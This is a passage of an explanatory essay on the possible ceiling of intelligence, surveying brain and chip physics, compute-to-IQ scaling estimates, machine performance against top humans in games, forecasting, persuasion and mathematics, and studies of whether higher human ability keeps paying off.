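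Grace was objecting to the claim that, because human brains are so alike, AI would pass quickly from the least able people to the most able. But her objection also limits what we can learn from Hsu. If his favourable variants are mostly the absence of harmful mutations, combining them would produce an undamaged human brain. This might be far better than von Neumann's, since everyone carries some harmful mutations, but we would learn little from it about how much further a new design could go. Genetic studies have found both common variants with tiny effects and rarer harmful mutations, so damage probably explains some, but not all, of the differences between people.

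### Neurons and chips

Even with the best genes, a brain would still be made of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people is based on this gap. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they add that biological computation tends to involve many steps at once rather than a long sequence, which makes it easier for fast hardware to keep up.

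Signals also travel faster in machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, while light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two million times as fast. A machine could therefore fill a building and still have shorter delays than a brain, so Hofman's limit on size doesn't apply to it.

Bostrom compares humans with other apes in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He says minor changes in brain volume and wiring had enormous consequences for humans, so he expects the much greater changes possible in machines to matter even more. The comparison gives his view some support, but it doesn't show which of the changes made the difference. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists better algorithms and new mental modules as advantages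 alongside greater speed.

Brains probably use less energy than computers for the same work, but no one knows how much less, because estimates of how much computation a brain does vary enormously. The human brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. If each synapse passes one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to between one and 100 operations, the brain does between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought that 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation of every neuron's firing would need about 10^18 operations a second, and one that included the chemistry inside the cells about 10^25.

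Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 simple operations a second and uses 700 watts. The table compares it with a 15-watt brain.

| Operations needed to match the brain, per second | Chips needed | Power used, compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 47 times |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 47,000 times |
| 10^25 | 10 billion | 470 billion times |

Newer chips are more efficient, but the improvement is tiny next to the uncertainty about the brain.

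Physics sets a minimum for the energy cost of computation. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 15 watts could power about 5 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, each one uses about five million times that minimum. The gap is smaller if an operation erases many bits, and each operation would use only about 5,000 times the minimum if the brain performed 10^18 a second.

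Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but it doesn't cap the total amount of computation. A computer can do more by using more power, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as nearly seven million brains. Because the limit applies only to erasing information, a reversible computer, which could run its steps backwards, would in theory avoid most of this energy use, though no one has built a practical one.

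### What more computation buys

A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that ability grows only with the logarithm of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a new algorithm that achieves the same result with a tenth of the computing power increases effective compute tenfold. If ability instead grew in proportion to computation, the physical limits would allow minds millions of times as able as ours.

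The estimate comes from comparing IQ tests with the benchmarks that researchers use to test AI. For a typical question on some IQ tests, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. On a typical benchmark, an AI system's success rate rises from 10% to 90% when effective compute grows about tenfold. If these increases in ability are the same size, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points:

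IQ = 100 + 50 × log₁₀(C/C₀)

If each tenfold increase in a system's effective compute adds 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 tenfold increases, or a billion billion times as much effective compute. The 50 points are uncertain, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases from IQ 100 to 200 | To 300 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
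| 50 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Better chips might supply about five tenfold increases before reaching the Landauer limit, and better algorithms perhaps another five, though that is a guess. The remaining eight would have to come mostly from more chips and electricity. Data centres already use about 1% of the world's electricity. An IQ of 1,000 would also require about a billion times as much training data.

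A machine that used all the Sun's power might have about 25 tenfold increases in computing power over today's AI chips. At 50 IQ points each, these would add 1,250 points. Including better algorithms brings the estimated ceiling for the solar system to around IQ 2,000, which is well above any human but far below the boldest claims, such as an IQ of 10,000.

A mind with an IQ of 250 would still be formidable. On this model, 50 extra IQ points raise the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81, so 100 extra points multiply them by 6,561. If a brilliant person with an IQ of 150 had a 1% chance of solving a problem, a mind with an IQ of 250 would have a 98.5% chance.

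The conversion from compute to IQ is much less certain than the arithmetic. How quickly benchmark scores rise depends partly on the mix of easy and hard tasks the designers choose. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project allows a more direct comparison by giving AI systems IQ questions kept off the internet. The best scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and 2026, while effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, an IQ of 1,000 would take 45 to 60 tenfold increases in effective compute. But AI abilities are so uneven that a whole-test score may understate the gain on each kind of question.

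Differences in intelligence among people are also hard to explain by compute alone. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* observes that the number of neurons in human brains varies less than twofold. Doubling the compute would add only about 15 IQ points, yet people commonly differ by much more, so the rest must come from something else, such as better organisation. The same problem arises with chimpanzees. Sotala cites Yudkowsky's observation that our brains are only about four times the size of theirs. A fourfold increase in compute would add 30 points, or 60 if the larger brain also learned from four times as much data, but the real gap seems far bigger.

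Better algorithms could help more than the estimate allows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an algorithm might double effective compute in a small training run but multiply it by 1,000 in a much larger one. If so, past gains may be a poor guide to how many tenfold increases remain.

The IQ scale is another weakness. The tests behind the estimate provide good data only between about 70 and 145, so an IQ of 1,000 is little more than a name for a system with 18 tenfold increases in effective compute. But the logarithmic pattern could hold even if the IQ numbers are meaningless. Each equal improvement would then take ten times as much effective compute as the one before, and even the Sun's power would be enough for only a limited number of them.

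That would limit the quality of thinking but not its speed or the number of minds. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains that developers can also increase both with better algorithms.

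## How far machines have passed the best humans, task by task

Machines that already outperform people give some direct evidence about a ceiling, while brains and chips give only indirect evidence. If a machine performs a task better than any person ever has, the ceiling on that task is at least as far above the best human as the machine is.

### Board games

Machines can't play noughts and crosses any better than the best humans, and they can play draughts only slightly better. Marion Tinsley, the best draughts player on record, lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he played 39 title games against a program called Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing the rest. Chinook's developers proved in 2007 that a game between two perfect players ends in a draw, so even a perfect player might not have beaten Tinsley often.

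Chess has more room above the best humans. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, while Stockfish, the leading program, is rated a little over 3,600 on the main computer lists. A gap of 750 points implies odds of about 75 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. That figure is rough because programs now earn their ratings almost entirely by playing other programs, and the link to human ratings comes from games played long ago.

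The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated a perfect chess player's rating at about 3,600. He measured how players' average error shrinks as their ratings rise, then extended the trend to zero error. Stockfish has since reached that rating and still makes mistakes, so either the estimate was too low or computer ratings are no longer comparable to human ratings.

Chess programs may still have few rating points left to gain. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, and the top programs nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. If a perfect player won 5% of its games against Stockfish and drew the rest, it would score 52.5%, a lead of only 17 rating points. But ratings are based only on results, so players with similar ratings can differ greatly in how they play. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces,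 and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves, most of which look pointless even to grandmasters.

Handicap games measure a machine's lead without relying on ratings. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, giving him a head start worth about a pawn in each. Komodo won one and drew three. More recently, a version of the program Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters at fast chess after starting without a knight.

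The lead in Go appears even bigger, judging by ratings. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 points in 2017, on a scale loosely tied to human ratings. The top-ranked person, Shin Jinseo, has a little over 3,800. If the scales match, AlphaGo Zero would be favored to beat him in a game by about 2,000 to 1. Newer programs are probably stronger.

The lead looks much smaller when measured in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones to have an even chance against a perfect player. In 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to the program Fine Art despite a two-stone handicap in his favor, and in 2019 Lee Sedol won one game and lost one against another program, HanDol, with the same handicap. If the old guess is right, today's programs are more than halfway from the best humans to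 perfect play. But the professionals had never seen a perfect player, so they may have underestimated one. Odds of 2,000 to 1 and a head start of two or three stones can describe the same lead, because slightly better choices over a hundred moves add up to a near-certain win.

People had not reached their own limit at Go when machines passed them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, and someone could easily have mistaken that plateau for a human ceiling. Play then improved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and professionals began to study with programs.

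Even within Go, the programs have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a bot running one of the strongest Go programs. He slowly surrounded its stones, a tactic few human players would have missed.

### Forecasting

Games have fixed rules and little hidden information, so they may be a poor guide to other work. Forecasting and persuasion are a better test, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain no meaningful lead over trained people in either.

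On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Forecasters who were closest to the truth for longest got the most points. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

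The cup is a weak test of the best humans, who may not have entered. It also rewards persistence in answering questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup. But only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those 54.

Metaculus runs a stricter test in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions, and it combines each group's answers into a team forecast. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

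score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The first two columns of the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third shows the probability that would earn the bots that score on an event that happened, if the professionals had given the event 80%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
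| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The last two gaps are small enough to be luck. Metaculus estimated that the bots' true average on the 99 questions the teams shared in spring was between −4.87 and 2.37. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

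Scores like these could mean that the bots are about to overtake people, or that unpredictable events hold both to the same limit. Two seasons are too few to tell which.

ForecastBench, another test, gives similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, and that teams that discuss questions do better. The firm has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the prediction was about teams too.

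Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the prediction-market prices that the test shows them. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did better than the price once he allowed for luck across so many comparisons. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already contain nearly everything anyone can know, although people sometimes beat it. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters' average Brier score on 16 races was 0.086, against Polymarket's 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska was still undecided, but their lead held whichever candidate won there. Elections were Narayanan and Kapoor's example, but this comparison didn't include an AI.

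Machines seem weaker at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports conversations with experts who thought AI was still worse at these than the top superforecasters.

So the prediction about forecasting has narrowly held. But the superforecasters' own success shows that today's best may not be the limit. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

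### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in a much larger experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 6,923 people online, in Britain and elsewhere, for 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three of their four studies, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a non-political chat.

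The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. Some had placed in the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
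| Tournament's top tenth | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters spent another eight hours in coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They may have improved slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

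The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared by then.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. They suggest its advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 normally and 12 when restricted. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation and still tied with the restricted AI.

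In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, and neither task quite tests that. Changing an opinion about policy isn't an action, and hardly anyone would say that giving a few pence to a children's charity harms them. A proper test might involve talking people into giving up their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it. The study is still evidence against the more general idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in typed conversations between strangers. People who argue face to face, or with someone who trusts them, may have advantages that the study didn't measure.

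### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, each with an answer that a computer can check. The best system solved about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. The mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a perfect score would show that one machine can match many specialists, each in their own field, but not that it can solve problems people can't.

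New theorems are better evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof is very good reason to believe a theorem, but it doesn't show that the theorem was hard to prove. Some questions are open only because few people have worked on them. Terence Tao made this point in early 2026 about the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, after AI systems began to solve some of them.

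The Riemann hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says he has also proved a broader version.

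Leading mathematicians tried and failed for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that a proof was at least beyond what people could do in that time. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time on the problem directly, because they saw no clear way to attack it. Claude also had human help. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions a rival human claim to a proof from the same day. If that proof is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis without Claude.

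The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. It ran to 17.4 million lines, which would take about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, or about five weeks of reading. So the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain all of the original proof's length, and people may yet learn to follow it.

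### Research without an answer key

Machines have done less well on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

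Two cases are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. Human work is usually rejected too, since NeurIPS turns down about three quarters of submissions. Its reviewers also often disagree. In 2021 the organisers sent some papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. So the result is weak evidence that machines are far below good human researchers, though it suggests they aren't far above them.

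Reliable checking helps a machine because it can make a very large number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. If a program such as Lean can identify the correct answers, the 495 or so failures waste only computing time. If a human judge instead accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, the judge will accept on average five correct answers and about 25 wrong ones, so only about one in six accepted answers is correct.

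Developers can also use checkable answers for training, by rewarding a model whenever it gets one right. This partly works for forecasting, since events eventually settle each question. Hindustan Times describes how start-ups rerun their bots on past questions with only the information available at the time. Developers can't train on a new ten-year forecast until the ten years are up, but they can use old questions. There may never be a clear answer to how valuable a research idea is.

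### Does human training data set a limit?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This shows that human ability doesn't limit every machine, though it might seem to limit language models, which start by learning to predict text that people wrote. The result may not carry over to most other tasks, because a program can use the rules of Go to determine who has won, and few tasks outside games have such rules.

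Even a model that only imitates people can surpass them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the games of chess players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500 (*Transcendence*, 2024). Weak players make different mistakes, so the move they collectively favour is often better than the one any one of them would choose alone. If 25 players each have a 70% chance of finding the right move, and their mistakes are independent, a majority finds it 98% of the time. Combining their choices doesn't correct mistakes that most players share. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 played no better than they did, apparently because their games were less varied.

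Yudkowsky adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. A model predicting the primes from the product would have to factorise it, which no known computer can do for large enough numbers. Human text therefore contains prediction problems that no human can solve, although a model trained on it may never learn to solve them either.

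How far models that also learn from rewards can improve depends on who or what gives the reward. A model rewarded by the proof checker Lean can go beyond any proof that people have found, whereas a model rewarded by human judges can improve only as far as they can recognise better work. That limit is still higher than what the judges could do themselves, since it is usually easier to see that a proof or a design is good than to come up with it.

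### More thinking or better thinking?

Much of the machines' lead comes from speed and volume. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it needs judgement less because it has time to look things up. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was only as persuasive as a well-coached debater.

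The Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network, which suggests good moves, with a search through many possible continuations. With the search, its Elo rating was 5,185. Without it, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a good professional and well below Lee Sedol. This suggests that the program's advantage over the best humans came from examining more positions than a human could.

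But better judgement can also replace a great deal of search. In 2018 DeepMind reported a 1,000-game chess match between its program AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero judged positions well enough to win 155 games and lose six, even though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million.

Whether a machine wins by speed or by insight makes no difference to someone who cares about capability, but it does matter for Chollet's claim that smart people are already close to the bound on efficiency. One test in mathematics would be to limit a model to the amount of reasoning a person could do in a career and see whether it could still prove the Riemann hypothesis. If it could, its advantage would have to come from better thinking or from having learned more mathematics beforehand.

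## Whether higher ability keeps paying off among humans

Scientists and inventors tend to score well on ability tests, but it is less clear whether an extremely high score helps them more than a very high one. If extra ability stops helping somewhere below the top of the human range, the practical ceiling on intelligence may be close. There is more reason to expect further gains above the human range if the ablest people still achieve much more than the very able.

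### The threshold hypothesis

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps people be creative up to an IQ of about 120 but adds little beyond that. American psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s. J. P. Guilford noticed that people with low IQs nearly always did badly on tests of original thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, while people with high IQs might do well or badly. In 1962, Jacob Getzels and Philip Jackson described two groups of pupils at a Chicago school, one with an average IQ of 150 and the other more creative but averaging 127. The two groups did equally well in their studies. Malcolm Gladwell made the hypothesis famous in *Outliers* (2008).

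Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which people who believe in the threshold often cite, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Terman began following about 1,500 gifted Californian children in 1921. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but the physicists William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whose scores as boys were too low for the study, did. Suppose one American in 200,000 won a Nobel Prize in science, and a very high IQ made a person 100 times as likely to win one. Terman would then expect 0.75 winners among 1,500 children, and would have a 47% chance of finding none.

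Comparing people within one profession can also make ability look less useful than it is. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores most, because a short player reaches that level only by being exceptional in some other way. Likewise, a scientist with an IQ of 120 may do as well as colleagues with an IQ of 150 because she is unusually persistent or imaginative, even if a higher IQ would have helped her.

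Creativity tests, such as listing uses for a brick, don't measure real achievements. In 2013, Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested 297 people and found IQ thresholds above which higher intelligence no longer predicted better scores on some measures of original thinking. They found no such threshold for what people had actually achieved in creative work.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is a more direct test. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam, so that even very able children would get different scores. Most participants were in the top 1% for their age in mathematical reasoning. On an IQ scale, the top 1% starts at about 135, well above the supposed threshold.

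In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had taken the test at age 13, more than 25 years earlier. Those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree, so better qualifications can't be the whole explanation. Still, most patents and papers are fairly ordinary achievements.

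Data on major discoveries are scarce, but *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) comes close to providing them by following contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country sends up to six teenagers, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. The sample was all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000, and their average score was 16 out of 42.

Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations in later life. At that rate, ten additional points would mean about 29% more publications and 52% more citations. In the table, higher scores were associated with larger proportional increases in the rarer achievements.

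| Achievement | Share of all contestants | Increase per extra point | Increase relative to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 5% |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 points | 10% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 points | 15% |

The last row depends on only about nine people. Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a doctorate were 50 times as likely as other graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Points on the hardest problems also predicted later success better than points on the easy ones, the opposite of what we would expect if extra ability stopped helping above some threshold.

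Winning an Olympiad medal could itself help contestants succeed later, for example by impressing universities. Agarwal and Gaulé checked for this by comparing contestants who just made a medal with those who just missed one. An earlier draft, Gaulé (2018), concludes that the link between scores and later success reflects differences in talent, not the effect of early success. "Talent" here may include years of practice, since the scores don't separate practice from innate ability.

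Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than those from rich countries with the same score, which is about the difference associated with a 13-point gap in score. What people can achieve with their ability therefore depends heavily on their universities, money and career options.

### Inventors in Finland

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) is a larger study that covers a wider range of ability. It matched the IQ scores of about 350,000 Finnish men with applications to the European Patent Office, and counted 4,754 inventors, or 1.4% of the men. Most of the scores came from tests the men took as conscripts at around 20.

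The test measured visuospatial reasoning, which involves finding patterns in shapes. A high score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor almost five times as much as having a high-income father did. The chance also rose faster at higher scores, and this acceleration was greater for inventors than for doctors or lawyers. The effect remained when the researchers compared brothers close in age, who share most of their family background. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a later version of the research, in which about 7% of men with the highest visuospatial score were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men who scored below the median.

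Agarwal and Gaulé nevertheless call the link between IQ and invention in Finland relatively weak. Both descriptions can be right, because the top scorers were at least seven times as likely to invent something as men in the bottom half, but about 93% of the top scorers invented nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes an estimate that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation the Finnish model explains, but the model may leave much unexplained about who becomes an inventor.

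### Top earners in Sweden

The main evidence for a plateau comes from pay. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

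Job prestige followed a similar pattern. Linköping University (2023) reports that cognitive ability was unrelated to differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes one explanation for the results at the top, which is that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a person is born into.

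In similar records from Finland, Terviö found that average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale, instead of levelling off as it did in Sweden. Of the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest of the test's nine grades. His draft is very preliminary, and he could not explain why the two countries differ. Future top earners in Sweden may have made less effort on the test, or the countries may count business income differently.

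Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't mean that extra ability had stopped raising pay. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able people are at a given level of pay, which is different from how much people earn at a given level of ability. Suppose a country has 1,000 very able workers and 10,000 others:

| Annual pay | Very able workers | Other workers | Very able share |
|---|---|---|---|
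| €60,000 to €100,000 | 200 (20% of them) | 400 (4% of them) | One third |
| Over €100,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (1%) | One third |

Average ability is the same in the higher pay bracket as in the lower one, but a very able worker is five times as likely as other workers to reach either bracket.

The test is also too coarse to show what happens at the very top. The Swedish figures use nine grades, and the highest normally starts at 1.75 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 126, so it would include both a good engineer and von Neumann.

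The value of extra ability in science could keep rising even if it made no difference to salaries above €60,000, because pay and discovery are different outcomes. A lawyer or fund manager can take a share of the money that passes through the firm, while a mathematician can't charge people for using a theorem. Some of the most able people also choose research over better-paid work.

### Einstein's lead over his colleagues

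None of these samples includes many people like Einstein. Some writers on AI use his case to argue that the benefits of higher ability rise even more steeply at the extreme. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein explained the jittering of particles in a liquid, proposed that light comes in small packets called quanta, and published special relativity. Ten years later he completed general relativity, his theory of gravity. Other physicists took years to catch up. Robert Millikan spent years testing Einstein's formula for how light knocks electrons out of metal and confirmed it, but still rejected the idea of quanta behind it.

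Einstein's brain was about the same size as his colleagues' brains and had the same basic design. Some people argue from this that small differences between minds near the top of the human range must have large effects on what those minds can do. A machine only slightly better than Einstein might then be as far ahead of him as he was of an ordinary physicist.

One weakness is that the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. If one physicist needs ten years to solve a problem and another needs eleven, the first becomes famous and the second has nothing to publish, though their abilities may be very similar. Several others were close to special relativity by 1905. The Olympiad results have the same weakness because they rely on the Fields Medal, and the judges award at most four medals every four years, however able mathematicians become.

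Fame can also exaggerate the gap. Merton pointed out in 1968 that eminent scientists get more than their share of the credit for joint work. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann found much of the geometry that general relativity needed, but few people outside physics have heard of him.

Einstein was also born at a good time. If he had been born in 1500, he would have had no theory of electromagnetism to start from, and if he had been born in 1950, someone else would probably have found relativity first. Timing can't explain why he did better than colleagues born at the same time, though he may have been lucky in his choice of problems. Von Neumann is better evidence of exceptional general ability, because luck with one problem doesn't explain important work in so many fields.

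Shockley, the physicist whom Terman had turned away, suggested in 1957 how modest differences between people could add up to large differences in output. AI Impacts cites his finding that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and responding well to criticism. If output depends on all eight multiplied together, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 26 times as much:

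1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

On this model, a machine 10% better than Einstein at all eight factors would do about twice as much work, since 1.1^8 is 2.14. If it were 10% better at only one, it would do 10% more.

The argument from Einstein also relies too heavily on the idea that similar brains have similar abilities. Einstein may have been born with a few easy improvements that gave little evolutionary advantage. In that case, a small change in his brain made him much better at physics. AI developers already train their systems on mathematics and science, so they may make the equivalent improvements long before a system reaches his level.

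### Aaronson and Pinker on a faster Einstein

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated whether "superintelligence" means anything. Pinker called the idea of general intelligence meaningless, because a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. In Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson admits that he can't define superintelligence, but he gives the example of a machine that says whatever Einstein would say and thinks 1,000 times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, Aaronson says, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

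Pinker replied that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including quantum physics and world politics, and that a faster machine would only produce his mistakes sooner. He also argued that there are exponentially many possible theories, so searching them 1,000 times faster hardly helps. Scientists make progress by searching the right small set of theories, which takes better thinking, and they still have to wait for experiments.

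Aaronson's answer to the point about search is convincing. His machine is a copy of Einstein, so it would already have his talent for finding short cuts, and it would also be faster. Aaronson concedes that Einstein might not have achieved much more with another thousand years, but he considers this a radical position rather than a reasonable default.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed in a comment on the debate. He argued that speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthrough. He accepted that a faster Einstein would have produced his great papers within about a week, but doubted that anyone could be confident about what would have come next.

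*Einstein-Years*, by the physicist who writes 4 gravitons, points out that Einstein spent his last decades looking for a unified theory of physics and apparently made no useful progress. If those decades ran from about 1925 to his death in 1955, Aaronson's machine would get through them in 11 days. The physicist doubts that age was the reason for the lack of progress. Einstein's background and interests were right for relativity, but they later led him to a theory that was never going to work.

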